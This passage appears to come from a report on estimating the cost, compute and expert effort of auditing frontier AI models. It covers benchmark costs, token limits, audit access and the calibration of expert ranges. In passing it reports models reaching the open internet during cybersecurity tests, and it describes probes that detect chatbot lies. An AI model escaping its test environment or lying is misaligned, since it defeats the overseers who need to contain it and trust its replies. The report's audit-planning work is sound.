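Scope can differ widely even between investigations of incidents. Anthropic has also asked METR to investigate, after Anthropic's models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Their agreement runs for eight weeks, and they can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR. Eight weeks is twice the time from agreement to publication at OpenAI. It contains 40 working days, while the OpenAI investigators had originally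 planned two days on site.

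## Uncertainty about the cost of testing a changing technology

Two auditors who run the same test can face costs that differ by a factor of several hundred. GAIA, for example, is a benchmark of questions that an AI agent answers by searching the web and reasoning about the results. By April 2026, one pass through it had cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the scaffold. The figures come from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face article in which the EvalEval Coalition, a group that works on shared formats for evaluation results, collected the costs of many benchmarks. Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. One agent cost $2,828 and answered 28.5% of the questions correctly, while another cost $1,686 and answered 57.6% correctly.

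### Price, scaffold, token limit and repeats

The GAIA figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that measures agents' cost and performance. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first large round of tests, which ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts at individual tasks cost about $40,000, an average of $1.84 each.

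The cost of computing for a test is a product of four numbers:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

The price per token depends on the model. In September 2025, a million input tokens cost $15 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 150-fold difference.

The number of tokens per attempt depends heavily on the scaffold, which controls how much text the model rereads at each step and how often it tries again. EvalEval reports that a $22,000 comparison of agents by the Exgentic project found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks, and names the scaffold as a main cause. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a paper on a shared database of evaluation results, reports that on another benchmark the choice of scaffold greatly affected costs without necessarily improving results. Kapoor and colleagues compared two agents whose accuracy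 on a web-browsing benchmark differed by two percentage points, and found a ninefold gap in cost, between $171 and $1,577. The two agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, so the scaffold explains only part of the gap.

Repeated tests matter because an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. EvalEval notes that performance on one customer-service benchmark can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times. Running every task eight times would have raised the cost of the leaderboard's tests from $40,000 to about $320,000.

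A hypothetical test of 100 tasks illustrates how these factors combine. It starts with one attempt per task, one million tokens per attempt and a price of $2 per million tokens.

| Change | Factor | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | $200 |
| A model with a higher price | × 5 | $1,000 |
| A scaffold that uses more tokens | × 3 | $3,000 |
| A higher token limit, which every attempt uses up | × 10 | $30,000 |
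| Eight attempts per task | × 8 | $240,000 |

None of these changes is extreme, but together they multiply the cost by 1,200. Because the factors are multiplied, an error of a factor of three in any one of them makes the whole estimate wrong by a factor of three. The same error in one small task on a list of staff hours would hardly affect the total.

The true spread is usually narrower than the product of the factors, because they affect each other. A higher token limit adds no cost to attempts that finish early, and a more capable model may need fewer tokens. But average costs from past tests can still be far from the cost of a new one. The web-browsing benchmark cost a little over $450 on average, yet Kapoor and colleagues estimated that running it on Claude Opus 4.1 would cost about $20,000, and left that test out.

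For many benchmarks, labour costs more than computing. Before the project built shared software, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week. At $20,000 per person-month, a person-week costs $5,000, which is more than the most expensive GAIA run. The shared software cut setup to hours, so estimates for the same test should differ greatly depending on whether the evaluator already has it.

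The testing software also needs maintenance. One update to OpenAI's interface broke several scaffolds. In another case, Kapoor and colleagues had to discard the results of an expensive set of tests because they discovered only afterward that the scaffold contained examples from the benchmark.

### Test-time compute

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training. Evaluators usually limit it by setting a maximum number of tokens per attempt. A low limit keeps a test cheap, but the model may fail only because it ran out of tokens.

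The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested models on hacking tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

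Each doubling of the token limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so further gains become increasingly expensive. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of 25 points from a limit 25 times as high. If the trend continued, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. The trend must eventually flatten because the success rate can't exceed 100%, but that may not happen until spending is far above the auditor's budget.

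According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. The evidence covers only hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. Still, a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most worrying. One of AISI's tests simulates an attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

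The token limit can change the conclusion of an audit. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this was about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million. A regulator with a two-hour threshold would have cleared the model in the cheaper test and flagged it in the more expensive one.

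Other subjects are less sensitive to the limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks with limits well above the usual. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the attempts they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit, tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain, points |
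|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks by text command | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains for the first two varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the limit rose by less than half. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached 10 million tokens, and all ten models that AISI tested on its shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual limit.

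An estimator therefore needs to know what a test covers before setting its computing budget. A limit of 16,000 tokens seems to be enough for HealthBench, while 50 million is too low to show where performance on hacking tasks stops improving. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different scaffold might produce gains where theirs did not, so the HealthBench result may not hold for every auditor.

### Where to stop spending

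When results keep improving, testing has no natural stopping point to set the budget, so the auditor has to choose one. There are several ways to do so.

Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the token limit is too low for the model to succeed, falls as the limit rises, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The limit at which it is lowest is the most economical, but may be too low for a safety audit, because a model that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts, at great expense, could still be dangerous.

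AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model stops solving new tasks as its limit rises. With this check, an auditor could tell when further spending is pointless, but not if the model is still solving new tasks at the highest limit the auditor can afford.

The auditor can also base the token limit on the threat model. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high spending show what well-resourced attackers could do, and results at low spending show what attackers with little money could do. An auditor concerned about a lone criminal with $1,000 has no need to spend $100,000 on one task, but a limit of $10 per attempt is far too low if the concern is a government. The token limit then becomes part of the audit's scope, and the client can decide it before asking for a price.

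Choosing the number of repeats is easier. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that ends the repeats once the score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97%, with little effect on the scores. The reduction depends on how many attempts were originally planned, and those benchmarks, which include mathematics and writing, are simpler than a 20-hour attack. The software also requires more attempts when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, so it probably saves least on tests for rare but dangerous behaviour.

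### Falling prices and rising bills

One might expect audits to get cheaper as computing does. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) examined the cost of running three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year because of better algorithms, better chips and more competition.

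Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and used many more tokens to reason. Across all models, the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. The average cost of running a well-known software engineering benchmark was roughly constant, but testing some models on it cost thousands of dollars.

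A frontier AI audit covers the newest models, so the price of last year's capability is mostly irrelevant. If a test costs $10,000 today and the trends continued for two years, testing a model with today's ability would cost between $100 and $400, while testing the best model available at that time would cost between $90,000 and about $3.2 million. An estimator who applied the falling price to the newest model would underestimate the cost by a factor of at least 200.

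These projections are only as reliable as the trends behind them, and the trend for the best models is based on only five to seven models per benchmark. The rate at which prices are falling is also uncertain. For the software engineering benchmark, the 90% confidence interval runs from an annual increase of about 47% to a 32-fold fall. Providers can also change prices abruptly. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 had dropped by 80% since its release.

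The falling price does help with some parts of an audit, such as repeating an old test on an old model to check a company's earlier claim, which should get cheaper every year. It also affects the threat. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, argues that thorough testing of new models may cost millions of dollars a year, but that many people will be able to afford the same capabilities soon afterwards. An auditor who tests only at spending levels that are affordable today may miss what ordinary users can do next year.

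### How access changes the effort

An auditor who can see inside a model may need less data to answer a question than one who can only read its replies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far one resource can replace another. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how many of the model's internal layers the probe had access to, how many queries or transcripts it was trained on, and how large it was.

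| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect whether a developer passed off the response to one input as the response to another | 1,500 small classifiers | More access |
| Detect whether a chatbot's reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one internal layer |

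Seeing inside the model hardly helped with estimating the gap between groups. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough outputs can estimate it from those alone.

Goyal and colleagues also tested probes for detecting swapped responses, scoring them by how often they would rank a swapped response as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's final yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5, however many queries they had and however large they were. No amount of effort would make this method work at that level of access, so a large number of person-months would be the wrong estimate for such an audit.

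Lie detection fell in between. Without access to internal layers, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90 on average, slightly less than the 0.92 reached with only 100 transcripts and access to a single layer. If an auditor had to label each transcript by hand, at five minutes each, the 100 transcripts would take about a day, while the 3,000 would take 250 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work.

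An estimate of effort is therefore meaningful only for a stated level of access. If the company withdraws some of that access after the auditor quotes a price, the work may take many times longer or become impossible. Access can be incomplete even in a close investigation. Goyal and colleagues note that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack could not query the main model involved.

The exact exchange rates are unlikely to apply to real audits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers trained for the purpose, and the third used a ready-made set of labelled lies. "Compute" in this study means the size of the probe, which had at most 200,000 adjustable numbers. An estimator therefore can't learn anything about the token limits discussed above from the finding that compute helped little with lie detection. The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained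 on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more access sometimes made it worse.

The results are also a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might get more from the same resources. For example, an auditor might find a way to detect swapped responses without access to the model's internals. The study gives good reason to think that access changes the amount of work, but weaker evidence of how much.

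### The number of releases

The yearly workload also depends on how often companies release models. A company that released one every two weeks, for example, would release 26 a year.

Running standard benchmarks on all 26 models would cost about $21,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800. Full audits would take far more work. At 54 person-months each, the low end of the Oxford worksheet, auditing all 26 models would occupy 117 full-time staff for a year, for a single company.

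Hardly anyone would audit every release in full. Suppose a company releases two major models, which get full audits, and 20 smaller updates in a year. The year's work equals four full audits if each update takes a tenth of the work of a full audit, and twelve if each takes half. The amount of work per update matters more than the number of major models, and it depends on how much earlier work the auditor can reuse. Some of that work will need redoing even when the developer announces no change. Kapoor and colleagues found that providers sometimes replace a model without notice while keeping the same name and address.

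Frequent releases also give auditors less time. With about two weeks between models, an auditor may not finish auditing one before the next is released. Kapoor and colleagues cut the running time of their tests from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once, but adding machines is less help with interviewing staff or settling disagreements about what a result means.

### AI help for auditors

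Auditors can use AI to write test software, run experiments and read transcripts, which should reduce the hours they need. But people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, which makes the reduction hard to estimate.

The best-known evidence is a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, in which experienced software developers did some tasks with AI tools and some without. They had expected AI to save them time, but their tasks took about 20% longer with it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*). The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but developers may well still misjudge how AI affects their speed.

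METR began a new experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. By February 2026 it had concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who refused probably benefited most from AI, so the results are likely to understate the time saved. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but describes its evidence for the size of the change as very weak.

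If auditing resembled this software work, an audit that took 100 person-months without AI would take between 62 and 109 with it, based on the wider interval. But auditing also includes much other work. If AI halved the time for 60% of an audit's hours and did nothing for the rest, the total would fall by 30%. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the other 40% of the hours would remain. An estimator should therefore identify which tasks AI speeds up before applying a single percentage to the whole audit.

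Timing a few tasks with and without AI would be better than relying on the auditors' impressions. METR's experience suggests that such comparisons are getting harder to run, because the people who know the tools best may refuse to work without them.

AI can also increase the amount of work that auditors attempt. The leaderboard's tests produced records of about 2.5 billion tokens. Much of that text is repeated, but reading all of it at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 60 years. Kapoor and colleagues used AI to search the records for four of the benchmarks and found the faulty scaffold that way. They had to define the behaviour they were looking for, run the searches and check a sample of the flagged results by hand. Without AI, they would presumably have read only a small sample of the records, which would have taken little time. The investigators at OpenAI also relied on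 AI for much of their reading. A count of the hours saved would not have captured the effect of AI in either case, because without it nobody would have done most of the work.

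## How to obtain ranges from experts, and how often such ranges hold

Even after the client has settled the scope and the token limit, most of the figures in a bottom-up estimate come from asking people. Suppose an auditor expects the tests of a model's hacking skills to take 10 to 40 person-months, and calls this an 80 per cent range. By convention, the remaining 20 per cent is split evenly, which means a 10 per cent chance that the work takes less than 10 person-months and a 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 40. If it takes 55, the auditor has not necessarily made a mistake, because about one in five such ranges should miss.

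### What an 80 per cent range claims

People often misread a range as a minimum and a maximum. The true maximum for these tests might be 200 person-months, if the developer's systems kept failing and the auditors had to start again. A budget of 200 would set aside money that the audit will almost certainly not need. But a planner who takes 40 for the maximum will have no reserve for the one case in ten that exceeds it.

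Unlike an expert's range, a statistical confidence interval is calculated from a sample and usually describes an average. Suppose ten past audits took 40 person-months on average, with a standard deviation of 20. If the figures follow a bell curve, the 80% confidence interval for the average runs from about 31 to 49. The 80% range for the next audit is much wider, from about 11 to 69, because audits differ from each other. With forty past audits, the interval for the average would shrink to about 36 to 44, but the range for the next audit would still run from about 14 to 66. An evaluator quoting for one audit needs the wider range.

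The spread of opinions in a group doesn't give an 80% range. Five experts may all give best guesses between 28 and 34 person-months, yet each may think that 10 or 90 is possible. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed experts on the future of AI, found that about half of the total variation in forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts. If the variation in audit estimates were split the same way, a range based only on the spread of best guesses would be about 70% as wide as it should be.

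### Scoring ranges against outcomes

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the ranges contain the true value. Measuring it requires many ranges and their outcomes. Here are ten invented tasks for which an estimator gave 80 per cent ranges in person-days.

| Task | Range | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance documents | 5–12 | 9 | Hit |
| Staff interviews | 4–10 | 14 | Over |
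| Data sampling | 6–15 | 11 | Hit |
| Setting up test software | 3–8 | 21 | Over |
| Standard benchmarks | 2–6 | 5 | Hit |
| Hacking tests | 15–40 | 62 | Over |
| Biology red-teaming | 20–60 | 48 | Hit |
| Reading transcripts | 8–20 | 35 | Over |
| Network security test | 10–25 | 8 | Under |
| Writing the report | 5–15 | 13 | Hit |

Five of the ten ranges held, a hit rate of 50% against a stated 80%. A well-calibrated estimator would get six or fewer hits by chance about 12% of the time, but five or fewer only about 3% of the time, so this estimator is probably overconfident. But these percentages assume that the tasks are unrelated. If a single problem with access to the model caused all four overruns, they should count as closer to one independent miss than four.

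Hit rates are easy to manipulate. An estimator could achieve an 80% hit rate by giving absurdly wide ranges for eight tasks and absurdly narrow ones for the other two. A scoring rule should therefore also penalise width. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses the interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance of the miss. The range for staff interviews above scores 6 for its width and 10 × 4 for the miss, a total of 46. A range of 4 to 16 would have scored 12. When the quantities differ greatly in size, *QuantSightBench* applies the score to their logarithms so that the largest ones don't dominate the result.

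### How often effort ranges hold

The best evidence on effort comes from software projects. Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken (2004), in *Better Sure than Safe?*, examined more than 100 projects in six organisations. About 30% of the projects had ranges for individual activities, but only three had recorded the actual effort in a form that allowed a comparison. Developers on those three had given minimum and maximum figures, and the actual effort was supposed to be very unlikely to fall outside them. It fell within the range for 33%, 44% and 21% of activities in the three projects, which had 49 activities in total. In 13 student projects with 90% ranges, the average was 62%.

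Wide ranges were no more likely to contain the outcome than narrow ones, so a reader could not tell the safe estimates from the risky ones by their width. In one of the industrial projects, the average range was 0.35 times as wide as the best guess, but it would have had to be about 3 times as wide as the best guess to contain 90% of the outcomes.

In a second study, 20 professionals at an e-commerce software company estimated the hours a project would take from its original specification, without knowing that the company had already completed it in about 2,400 hours. They were supposed to be 90% confident in their ranges, but only two of the 20 ranges included that figure. All 20 best guesses were too low. Because the ranges all concern one project, they are weaker evidence about calibration than ranges for 20 separate projects would be, but the project's leader had reported no exceptional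 problems.

Research on the planning fallacy has found similar results for time estimates. The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe one's own project will go as planned while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses.

| | Average days from the survey |
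|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| If everything went as poorly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual | 55.5 |

These averages leave out four students who had not finished two semesters later. Fewer than half of the students finished by even their worst-case date. In a second study, students were on average 74% certain that they would finish an academic task by their predicted date, but they finished only 37% of the tasks by then.

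Buehler and colleagues also had students think aloud while they made a prediction. About 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the task, 7% about their own past experience and 3% about possible problems. In a later experiment, the fallacy disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the prediction. People who predicted how long somebody else would take erred in the other direction and expected the work to take longer than it did.

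Thesis dates are weaker evidence for audits than software hours are, because person-months measure hours worked, and a student may hand in a thesis three weeks late without having worked any more hours on it. The students' predictions were too optimistic but still informative, since those who predicted later dates tended to finish later (correlation 0.77). Similarly, an expert whose ranges are consistently too low can still tell a planner which of two audits will be larger.

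### Why the ranges are too narrow

This seems to happen partly because people ignore the stated confidence level. Jørgensen and colleagues asked four groups of students for effort ranges for the same programming task, at confidence levels of 50%, 75%, 90% and 99%. If effort followed a bell curve, the 99% ranges should have been almost four times as wide as the 50% ones. The median width was 0.8 times the best guess at 50% confidence and 0.7 times at the other three levels.

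This result fits a more charitable view, suggested by a commenter on *The case for overconfidence is overstated* on the forum LessWrong. According to the commenter, a useful range in everyday life holds about half the time, so people find a request for a 90% range strange and respond with a normal-sounding range. On this view, they misunderstand the question more than they misjudge the task. That would explain a hit rate of 50 or 60% quite well, but not 21% or two out of 20, so the professionals must also have misjudged the work.

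Developers also had reasons to keep their ranges narrow. One told Jørgensen and colleagues that a very wide range would look like incompetence. The researchers then showed 37 software professionals the estimates of two imaginary developers alongside the actual effort. Both developers claimed 90% confidence, but one gave narrow ranges that held for three of five tasks, and the other gave wide ranges that held for four. Thirty-five of the 37 preferred the developer with the narrow ranges. An evaluator bidding for an audit probably faces the same pressure, because a client comparing quotes of "20 to 30 person-months" and "10 to 90" may well think the first bidder is better informed.

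### Forecasts about AI

There is little data on how often experts' ranges on AI questions contain the true value, because most published scores are for probabilities of events or single best guesses. These scores still show how experts' judgements about AI tend to go wrong.

In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with what happened. On four tests of AI, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts gave the eventual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. If those were the chances of a result at least that good, the superforecasters' 80% ranges would have missed three of the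 four results and the experts' ranges one. Four results are far too few to estimate a hit rate. The same forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

Later forecasts about AI did better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the median forecasts of 421 people, which were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on one. But the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Benchmark scores usually can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast can be, but audit effort, like revenue, has no such ceiling.

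AI progress has often outpaced experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which experts forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, and one model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, similarly found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most over 18 months, and AI experts somewhat less. An auditor who makes the same mistake will set aside too few resources for testing the abilities of next year's models.

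### Asking for a range, step by step

Sound elicitation starts with defining the quantity. For example, an interviewer could ask how many person-months the auditor's staff and subcontractors will spend, from signing the contract to the final report, on testing one model for three named threats with grey-box access. The question should also specify whether to count the developer's staff. "How much work is an audit?" would be too vague. The definition is good enough if two people with the same timesheets would arrive at the same number.

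Experts need technical knowledge, but it may not be enough. In the e-commerce study, the software developers' best guesses averaged 665 hours, while those of the managers who handled contracts and customers averaged 1,487, closer to the actual 2,400. The only two ranges that contained the actual figure came from those managers. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that the developers listed the tasks in more detail and left some out. A panel on audits should therefore include people who have managed whole evaluations as well as people who run the tests, and it should record who stands to gain from a high or low figure. A panel of eleven, like that of Stein and colleagues, is reasonable if several members know each task.

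Each expert then answers alone. The facilitator asks for the lowest and highest plausible figures, with reasons, before asking for a best guess. An expert who starts with a best guess of 25 tends to set the low and high figures only a little below and above it. Asking for the extremes first makes the expert imagine an audit in which everything is ready, then one in which the test software fails and half the tests need repeating.

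The facilitator asks last how likely the true figure is to fall between the two limits the expert has given, rather than asking for an 80 per cent range from the start. People seem to be better at judging a range than at producing one for a set confidence level. Jørgensen and Teigen found in an earlier experiment that overconfidence disappeared when estimators only had to state their confidence in a fixed range, such as 50 to 200 per cent of the best guess.

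The facilitator can then convert the answers to a common confidence level, such as 80%. Suppose an expert gives a low of 10, a high of 60, a best guess of 25 and a confidence of 60%. A common rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, which gives a range of 5 to about 72. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, this range is too narrow, and the factor should be about 1.5, which gives roughly 2 to 78. Stretching the range can also produce a negative effort estimate when the low figure is close to zero. Working with ratios instead of differences avoids that.

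The psychologist Jon Baron, whose comments appear in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks that no mathematical correction for ranges that are too narrow works consistently, because the problem is psychological. But he thinks that changing how people approach the question may help a lot.

After the first round, the facilitator shows everyone the answers without names and asks for the reasons behind them. If the experts pictured different jobs, the panel should correct the question before anyone changes a number. The experts then revise their answers in private, so nobody has to give way to a senior colleague in public.

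Discussion seems to help, though experts remain overconfident. When the 20 e-commerce professionals discussed the project in teams of four, two of the five team ranges included the actual effort, compared with two of the 20 individual ranges. The improvement came from higher best guesses, since the ranges were no wider.

### SHELF, IDEA and Cooke's method

Three established procedures combine these steps differently. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, came from statisticians at the University of Sheffield. IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Roger Cooke, a mathematician in Delft, developed the third, which he called the classical model.

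| | SHELF | IDEA | Cooke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Yes, after private answers | Yes, between two rounds of private answers | Not required |
| Group result | One distribution that the experts agree a neutral observer would hold | Average of the revised answers, usually with equal weights | Weighted average, with more weight for experts who did well on test questions |
| Main requirement | A skilled facilitator | Two rounds, which can take place online | About ten or more test questions with known answers |

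The order of questions described above, with confidence last, comes from IDEA. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, 2010) tested it on epidemiologists and ecologists. Once converted to the 80% level, their ranges contained the true value about 68% of the time, which is still too low but much better than in most earlier research. Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the whole procedure with 76 people, who predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages nearly always outperformed individual estimates, and discussion improved both.

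Cooke's method has the largest record of scored results, because every study includes test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017) re-examined 33 studies, using some of the test questions to weight the experts and the rest to score the results. In most studies, weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally. Critics such as Robert Clemen have questioned how much of this advantage holds on new questions, since an expert can easily score well on a dozen test questions by luck.

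SHELF has less evidence of this kind. Panels generally use it for quantities that nobody will measure soon, such as the long-term effect of a new drug, and each panel produces only one answer per question. Its main advantage is that experts must defend a single result, which leaves a written record of their reasoning. For audits, IDEA looks like the most practical choice for now. It needs neither a long workshop nor a stock of test questions, and a panel can switch to performance weights once it has enough scored ranges.

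### Combining two experts who disagree

Suppose expert A gives an 80 per cent range of 10 to 20 person-months and expert B gives 40 to 100. The simplest way to combine these ranges is to average their end points, which gives a group range of 25 to 60.

The alternative is to average the probabilities that the experts give for the effort being below a given figure. The low end of the group range is the figure at which this average reaches 10%. B sees almost no chance of effort that low, so A's probability has to reach 20%, which happens at about 11 if A's probability is spread evenly between 10 and 20. By the same reasoning, the high end is the figure at which B's probability reaches 80%, which is about 93. The group range is therefore 11 to 93.

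| Method | Group range, person-months |
|---|---|
| Averaging end points | 25–60 |
| Averaging probabilities | 11–93 |

A's entire range lies below 25, and B considers most of the figures above 60 plausible. On average, the two experts would put the chance that the true figure lies between 25 and 60 at less than one in four. Calling 25 to 60 an 80 per cent range would misrepresent them both.

Averaging end points makes more sense when the experts have the same job in mind and their ranges mostly overlap. Their disagreement may then be little more than noise, so it need not widen the result much. For ranges of 10 to 40 and 20 to 60, averaging end points gives 15 to 50, while averaging probabilities gives roughly 12 to 57. But if both experts are overconfident, the range from averaging their end points will be just as overconfident.

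Averaging probabilities is better when the experts disagree about how the work will go and one of them could be right. With well-calibrated experts, it tends to give ranges that are somewhat too wide, but this is tolerable because effort ranges are usually too narrow. Neither method is useful if A and B had different scopes in mind, because the panel then has answers to two different questions and should report them separately.

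### Whether anyone is expert enough

A sceptic could object that a careful procedure only makes guesses look scientific, because the expertise it relies on doesn't exist. An expert on a task is normally someone who has done it repeatedly and seen the results, and almost nobody has run many full audits of a frontier developer. Nobody can weight experts by performance without cases to test them on.

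Research on forecasting the arrival of human-level AI supports part of this objection. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can score forecasts of an event that has not happened. It also warns that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones, and that knowing a field is a different skill from forecasting it.

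Audits happen repeatedly and end within months or a few years, unlike the arrival of human-level AI, so experts can begin to build a record now of how often their ranges hold. If the auditors of the six companies in the White House accord each wrote down ranges for ten tasks before starting and recorded the hours afterwards, there would be 60 scored ranges. These would not be fully independent, but there would be more of them than the 49 activities that Jørgensen and colleagues could find in industry.

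Feedback of this kind helps, but slowly. In one experiment, 12 software professionals gave 90% ranges for 30 maintenance tasks and learned the actual effort after each one. Their ranges held for 64% of the first ten tasks, 70% of the next ten and 81% of the last ten.

Many experts have also done parts of an audit, such as testing a company's network, setting up a benchmark or red-teaming a model for weeks. Evaluators have timesheets for such work, which can be used to write good test questions as long as the panel has not seen the answers. For example, experts who had not read about the Hugging Face investigation could be told that the original plan was two days and asked to estimate how many person-days the investigators spent at OpenAI's premises. Experts who estimate the parts well can still get the total wrong, however, because people forget whole tasks.

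These replies seem to me too weak to justify much trust in the ranges that experts give today, but strong enough to justify asking for ranges. Inexperienced experts would otherwise usually give a single figure, which hides how little they know. Until somebody has checked such ranges against outcomes, readers should take "80 per cent" as a statement of how confident the experts feel.

### Language models as estimators

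If human experts are scarce, an estimator might ask a language model instead. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, tried this for a proposed federal rule that would have required companies to report quarterly on advanced AI models and large computing clusters. Rinehart told three chatbots to act as compliance officers and asked how many hours compliance would take in the first year.

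| Source | Hours per company, first year |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 280 |
| Official estimate | 333 |
| Grok | 380 |
| Claude | 1,140 |

The highest answer was about four times the lowest. Rinehart concludes from this and two California rules that officials probably underestimate the burden. But for the federal rule, one model's answer was below the official figure and another's was close to it.

The official figure is also an estimate. The agency had estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for "between zero and 15 companies", and Rinehart divided that by 15. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each, not far from Claude's answer. Industry groups also told the agency that 5,000 hours was much too low. The test therefore shows that the models disagreed, but not which was right. Nor do single figures from three models make an 80 per cent range, for the same reason that the spread of experts'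 best guesses does not.

Models have improved a lot since March 2025, and newer tests compare their ranges with known outcomes. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 questions drawn from the news, such as the size of a silver shortage. The ranges contained the correct answer 61.5% to 79.1% of the time, depending on the model. For most models, this rate was above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000.

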